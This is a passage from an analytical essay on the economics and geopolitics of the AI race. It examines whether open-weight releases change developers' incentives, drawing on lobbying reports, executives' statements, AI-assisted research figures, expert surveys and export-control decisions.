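Many signatories sell complements to AI models, such as chips and cloud services, although the letter promises competition among those suppliers as well as among model developers. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* likewise notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and adds that many of the letter's backers want to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic.

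Both of those companies cited national security when they lobbied for limits on Chinese open models, according to the New York Times. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarizes the Times report, which draws on more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry. Government officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta pushed back, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

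The companies give a different account. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". According to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, he wants tighter controls on chip exports, action against Chinese companies that misuse American models, and mandatory safety tests for open and closed models alike. Amodei had warned about the dangers of open models for years before K3 threatened his company's sales, so commercial interest can't be his only reason.

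Still, his proposals would help a closed leader, because chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would lengthen the open-weight lag. Habibi's theory predicts this behavior from a company with a large lead. If the Times is right, the lobbying is also fairly good evidence that the two companies expect open models to cost them money, but it isn't good evidence that they would train less in response.

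By mid-October the US government had not put Chinese developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower approach that combines limits on government purchases, technical defenses against distillation and support for American open models. The argument over distillation therefore led Washington to encourage American companies to release more open models, which brings more well-funded developers into competition with the Chinese ones.

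### Whether open developers race one another

Developers who publish their models might compete less, since they aren't protecting secrets. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) looked for competition on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They took the most downloaded base models released in each month of 2024 and traced 66,935 models that other people had adapted from them within a year. They then counted the "likes" each adapted model had received by February 2026.

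Each extra day between the release of the base model and the adaptation was associated with slightly fewer likes, and a 100-day delay with about 10 percent fewer. Adaptations released in a crowded week also did worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that openness doesn't remove the pressure to be first. But models released earlier had more time to collect likes, and the analysis doesn't adjust for this directly, so some of the penalty for lateness may just reflect the models' ages.

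Even without that problem, the study couldn't show whether DeepSeek and Moonshot race each other. It covers people who adapt finished models, often cheaply, and has no data on how much the base models' developers spend or how fast they work. Recent releases are more suggestive. Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max within days of K3, and Meta compared Muse Spark Open directly with the leading Chinese models. Developers who want programmers to build on their model gain from having the best open one, so they compete for that position even though the price is close to the cost of serving the model. This competition could keep improving the best free model, and closed developers would then have to improve theirs to have something to sell.

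### Sponsors who can stop

A company that releases its models openly while it is behind, then keeps its best model closed once it catches up, still wants the whole commercial prize. Meta's October releases lower what others can charge for models at Muse Spark's level but leave Meta free to charge for Wonder, so they reduce its rivals' income without reducing its own reason to race. In the formal models of the race, by contrast, the prize shrinks for everyone.

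Sponsors could also stop publishing models. If they did and the frontier kept moving, the four-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for early 2026 would grow to ten months after six months. A closed developer deciding now whether to train a model to sell in 2028 has to guess whether free rivals will exist then. The more it expects sponsors to stop, the less today's free models discourage it from training the model.

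Having several sponsors gives some protection, but only if they decide independently. Suppose four developers each have a 70 percent chance of publishing for another year. The chance that at least one continues is over 99 percent if they decide separately, but only 70 percent if one government decides for all four. Alderson thinks Beijing might one day merge its AI developers into one or two national laboratories, as it has merged companies in rail and other strategic industries, though he offers no evidence that it plans to. Nvidia, Meta and the American startups make the supply less dependent on a single government than it was in 2025.

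A developer can also release a model's weights but put conditions on their use. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.6 requires any company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently in its product, and Mistral limits commercial use of some of its models. Alderson takes these terms, along with the withheld models at Meta and Alibaba, as signs that developers are becoming less open with their weights. He wrote before Meta returned to open release, and he counts DeepSeek as an exception.

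Some restrictions on open models don't affect the race. A company that has to show the name "Kimi K2.6" can still run the model without paying Moonshot, so hosts can still push the price down toward the cost of serving. A license that barred other companies from selling the model's answers would remove that price pressure, even though anyone could still download the weights. A longer wait before publishing the weights would also remove it until they came out. If Moonshot had held back K3's weights for six months instead of eleven days, no other host could have sold the model until January 2027, and closed developers would have faced one more closed rival until then.

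## Commercial and strategic prizes in what developers and governments say and do

A free model lowers what rivals can charge for answers of the same quality. It has much less effect on what a developer or government gains by using a better model before anyone else can, for example to find flaws in an opponent's software or to help design the next model. How open release affects the race therefore depends partly on whether developers and governments want revenue or early use of better models. Company heads and officials usually mention both.

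### Cheaper training and bigger budgets

About a week after DeepSeek published R1, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that cheaper training leads companies to spend "more, not less". In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. An idea that doubles efficiency would let a company reach 40 percent for $5 million. Amodei expects the company to spend at least as much as before and train a smarter model.

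Whether more efficient training leads a company to spend more depends on what the extra ability is worth. In Amodei's illustration, every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. If each point is worth the same amount to the company, the most profitable budget is about 8.7 times the value of one point, however efficient training becomes. As efficiency improves, the company gets a better model for the same money. The budget grows only if later points are worth more than earlier ones.

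OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this claim in *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025. He wrote that the value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially, and that he therefore saw no reason for investment to stop growing soon. Neither he nor Amodei offered measurements of that value.

Amodei's argument is also about the cost of training, not the price of the finished model. Cheaper training helps every developer, but free weights take income from developers that sell their models. Amodei adds that companies' budgets are "limited only by the company's financial resources", and Nathan Lambert expects open models to reduce those resources. Amodei could therefore be right about cheaper training and Lambert about free weights.

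Altman's reaction to R1 is better evidence of how a closed developer responds to a free rival. He wrote on X on January 27, 2025 that the model was impressive for its price, that a new competitor was "invigorating", and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Few heads of closed developers have said so plainly that a free model made them release sooner. But he didn't name the releases, and OpenAI had already scheduled o3-mini, which came out that week. An earlier launch also doesn't necessarily mean a bigger training budget.

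### What company heads say they want

In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told the *Access* podcast that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrived early. In his essay of August 10, 2026, he wrote of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this line as an example of the race narrative in the United States.

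By September 2026 the head of Anthropic was asking the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" on safety. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then having companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and eventually reaching an agreement with authoritarian governments. He said coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", while their companies kept investing in more capable systems. Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

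Critics see a commercial motive in Amodei's call to slow the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he made it. The company was preparing to sell shares, claimed a potential market of $30 trillion, and had just completed two profitable quarters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new rules would burden newcomers more than established companies, and that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to closed developers.

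Most of Anthropic's policy requests would serve either a commercial or a strategic motive, so they don't show which one is behind them. In June 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark asked Congress for tighter export controls on computing power and for export restrictions on "certain model weights", arguing that they were needed to protect America's strategic advantage (Clark, 2025). In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued for a "commanding lead" for democracies by 2028 to avoid a destabilizing neck-and-neck race. The paper's proposed chip controls and curbs on distillation would also protect Claude's sales.

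The policy paper also contains an argument against the claim that open models calm the race. If states race hardest when they are nearly level, as firms do under the escape-competition effect, open release intensifies their rivalry by narrowing the gap. But a state that falls far behind may also take risks. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis, even if the advantage never appears.

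### Using the best model to build the next one

Much of the strategic prize in Amodei's essays comes from AI that helps to build better AI. He wrote in January 2025 that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because of this. In the September 2026 essay he said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build better AI.

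Suppose a new model lets its developer do research 1.5 times as fast. The developer uses the model privately for two months and then puts it on sale, and an open-weight model matches it four months later. If rivals can't use the new model until then, the developer does nine months' worth of research in six months and gains three months on them. If the open-weight model arrives two months after the sale starts instead of four, the period of exclusive sales halves, but the research gain falls only from three months to two.

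Rivals can often buy access as soon as the model goes on sale, although closed developers usually forbid customers to train competing models on its answers. When rivals can buy access, the developer's research gain comes only from the two months when the model was private, and the later open release doesn't change that. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to customers in China, so free weights give Chinese developers' engineers something they can't easily buy.

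Keeping models private for a long time can also slow the followers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers were about six or seven months behind in late 2026, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models, methods and published ideas. If American companies kept their models back for another six months, Chinese developers would have about six months' less material to learn from, so the true gap might not shrink. The estimate of 13 or 14 months is close to one from November 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which says America has a tenfold advantage in computing power, equivalent to one or two years of progress.

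The formal models mostly leave this advantage out. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, firms can hide a new AI model before deploying it, but it earns nothing until its release, and a firm's top speed doesn't depend on how capable its models are. If a hidden model also sped up research, firms would presumably find it even harder to hold back.

### How much research AI does

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also wrote in June that AI could not yet design its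 successor without people, and that reaching that point was "not inevitable".

OpenAI announced on September 6, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

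A company can automate most of its programming without speeding up its research much. If writing code takes a third of a project's time and AI does it ten times as fast, the project takes about 70 percent of the original time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the rest of the work would take two-thirds of the original time, so research could go at most 1.5 times as fast. Running experiments on scarce chips is probably a large part of that remaining work.

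An outside test suggests that judgment is another obstacle. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and newer models may do better. Unlike the companies' figures, which count the work AI did, this test assessed the quality of the work.

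Whether research gains speed up further gains also depends on how quickly good ideas run out. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling its software's efficiency doubles the rate of research. Suppose one doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If doubling the total amount of research ever done makes the software 2.3 times as efficient, the next doubling of efficiency takes about 10.7 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If it makes the software only 1.6 times as efficient, the next doubling takes about 16.7 months, and progress slows down. Progress stays steady if doubling total research exactly doubles efficiency. Estimates for narrow fields such as computer vision and chess programs fall on both sides of that threshold.

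The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that an explosion of this kind is unlikely because ideas get harder to find and other bottlenecks remain. Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility seriously, list his paper among the strongest against it. If Thorstad is right, a private model gives its developer a lead of a few months that rivals can close, and open release shortens that lead. If he is wrong, those months could make the lead permanent, and a model published afterward would hardly matter.

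### What officials say

American officials mostly describe a contest that one country will win. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before anyone else. The White House named its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race*. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, said that America was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In September 2026 Trump answered calls to slow down with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter."

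*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, connects these remarks with a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In it, two players' choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and their uncertainty about whether there is a prize. The column interprets Trump's and Bessent's words as setting the winner's advantage to its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement. Open release would narrow the gap in the race model, but it wouldn't change what the officials believe the winner gets.

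Chinese leaders also call AI strategic, though they talk more about using it. The State Council's 2017 development plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main AI innovation center by 2030. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and practical applications. That July, Premier Li Qiang told a Shanghai conference that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a global organization for cooperation. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, describing Amodei's 2026 proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" over advanced technology.

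Astral Codex Ten describes China's plan as "fast follow". China would accept models a year or two behind America's while it built its own chip industry, and would try to win by putting AI into factories, drones and weapons sooner. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. But some Chinese companies talk differently. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the goal.

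### Whether there is a strategic prize to win

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese government race to AGI or superintelligence. In his view, people in American companies and government used the idea of a race to argue against regulation and for more public support. He also warned that a real race could start if each side came to believe the other was racing.

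In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology more by spreading it through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the industry that makes it. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and standardized production through many more industries and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan took much of the world market for electronics, yet the United States made wider use of computers. Ding attributes much of the difference to how many ordinary engineers and technicians each country trained, rather than to its top scientists.

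In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei's essay that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but asks how a small lead in models would become military domination, and why factories, energy, skilled workers and alliances would stop mattering. He also asks why anyone should expect the United States to still control AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

Amodei would probably answer that earlier technologies didn't improve themselves. Electricity couldn't design better generators, so a few months' lead in generators was worth little. A capable enough AI might also do much of the work factories need to adopt it, such as writing software and training staff. Rendall and colleagues cite skeptics who reply that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and also report an argument that espionage could quickly wipe out any advantage.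 The historical cases are more relevant if AI improves gradually.

Some advantages don't depend on an intelligence explosion or wide adoption. A government benefits from finding software flaws a few months before its opponents do, as Anthropic hoped defenders would in Project Glasswing. The government loses that advantage once an open-weight model has the same ability.

If national power comes from adopting AI widely, as Ding's theory holds, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters little, and free weights let any country with enough engineers and chips start catching up in how widely it uses AI. Open release would lower the strategic stakes of being first. Governments would still compete to train engineers and get firms to use AI, and they might give models away to win that competition. On Amodei's view, open release shortens a lead that could be decisive, so the leader has more reason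 to hurry.

### What the expert surveys measured

Experts are worried about racing, but their answers don't separate the commercial prize from the strategic one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 using a three-round Delphi study, in which panelists see each other's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. The panel scored "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 out of 5 for expected harm, level with dangerous capabilities and above the other 22 risks. It gave a 16.6 percent chance that such competition would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

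The study defined competitive dynamics as a race by developers or "state-like actors" to maximize "strategic or economic advantage", and the published definition doesn't mention open models. An expert who worried only about price competition and one who worried only about military rivalry would have rated the same item. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarize beliefs and are not measured frequencies. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell below 10 percent under a scenario with pragmatic safety measures, so the panel seems to have thought policy could ease the danger.

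A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers is relevant to the self-reinforcing loop. According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They were forecasting a distant event, and few of them had seen AI do much research. But the survey shows that many people who build the technology believe in a very large prize, and companies act on such beliefs.

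### Conduct that would reveal the motive

Losses are weaker evidence of a strategic motive than they seem, because investors will pay for years of losses if they expect profits later. Anthropic lost money early on but was making an operating profit by the second quarter of 2026, which is consistent with a commercial motive. Stronger evidence would be a developer that kept spending after its backers had stopped expecting sales. Chinese companies come closer to this. 80,000 Hours estimates that the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and says that giving models away makes it hard to earn more. Several of them have rich parent companies, though, and others may expect to charge for their models later.

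Turning down revenue is more revealing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also admitted that being in front speeds up the whole field, and proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Outsiders can check some such sacrifices, such as limiting who may buy a model, but a developer might make them for safety, for strategy or because it lacks the chips to serve everyone.

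The time between finishing a model and selling it could help show whether a developer mainly wants sales or a research advantage. A developer that wants sales should release sooner as the open-weight lag shrinks, since every month of delay uses up part of the period in which it can charge a premium. One that mainly wants the research advantage should keep its best model private for longer, because open models can't take away the months of private use. Safety testing also causes delays, so outsiders would need to know why a developer waited.

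A company's decision to keep chips for itself needs to be interpreted with the same care. Either future sales or the research advantage could justify Anthropic's choice to keep most of its computing power in early 2026 while customers wanted more. An open release can also make internal use cheaper. If an hour on a chip earns $5 from customers, using it for research costs $5 in lost sales. If a free model forces the developer to lower its price and the same hour earns $3, the research costs only $3. A developer that has already paid for its chips is then in the same position as the shoe manufacturer that can't dismiss its engineers.

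Governments show a strategic motive when they spend money without expecting a commercial return, but so far they have spent little on frontier models compared with companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. In January 2025 Chinese state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), in addition to local subsidies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together had about $410 billion in capital expenditure that year. Private investors are paying for most of the race and want a return, so a smaller commercial prize could slow it unless governments stepped in.

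Export controls are the clearest case of a government giving up money for a strategic lead, but the United States hasn't applied them as if every month mattered. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. By August it had agreed to let the sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December Trump offered to allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 percent. Woodhouse makes the same complaint in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* about Sacks, who warned that America would lose its place as the leading country if it lost the race, but also wanted Nvidia to sell China all but its newest chips. Supporters answer that the sales keep China dependent on American technology, which is also a strategic argument, but one suited to a long contest.

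China has also acted as if the contest will be long. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September 2026 that Beijing had avoided H200 chips in order to develop its own chip industry. Chinese developers were short of computing power at the time, so this probably slowed their next models. A government that believed the first country to build AGI would win everything within a few years would have bought the chips.
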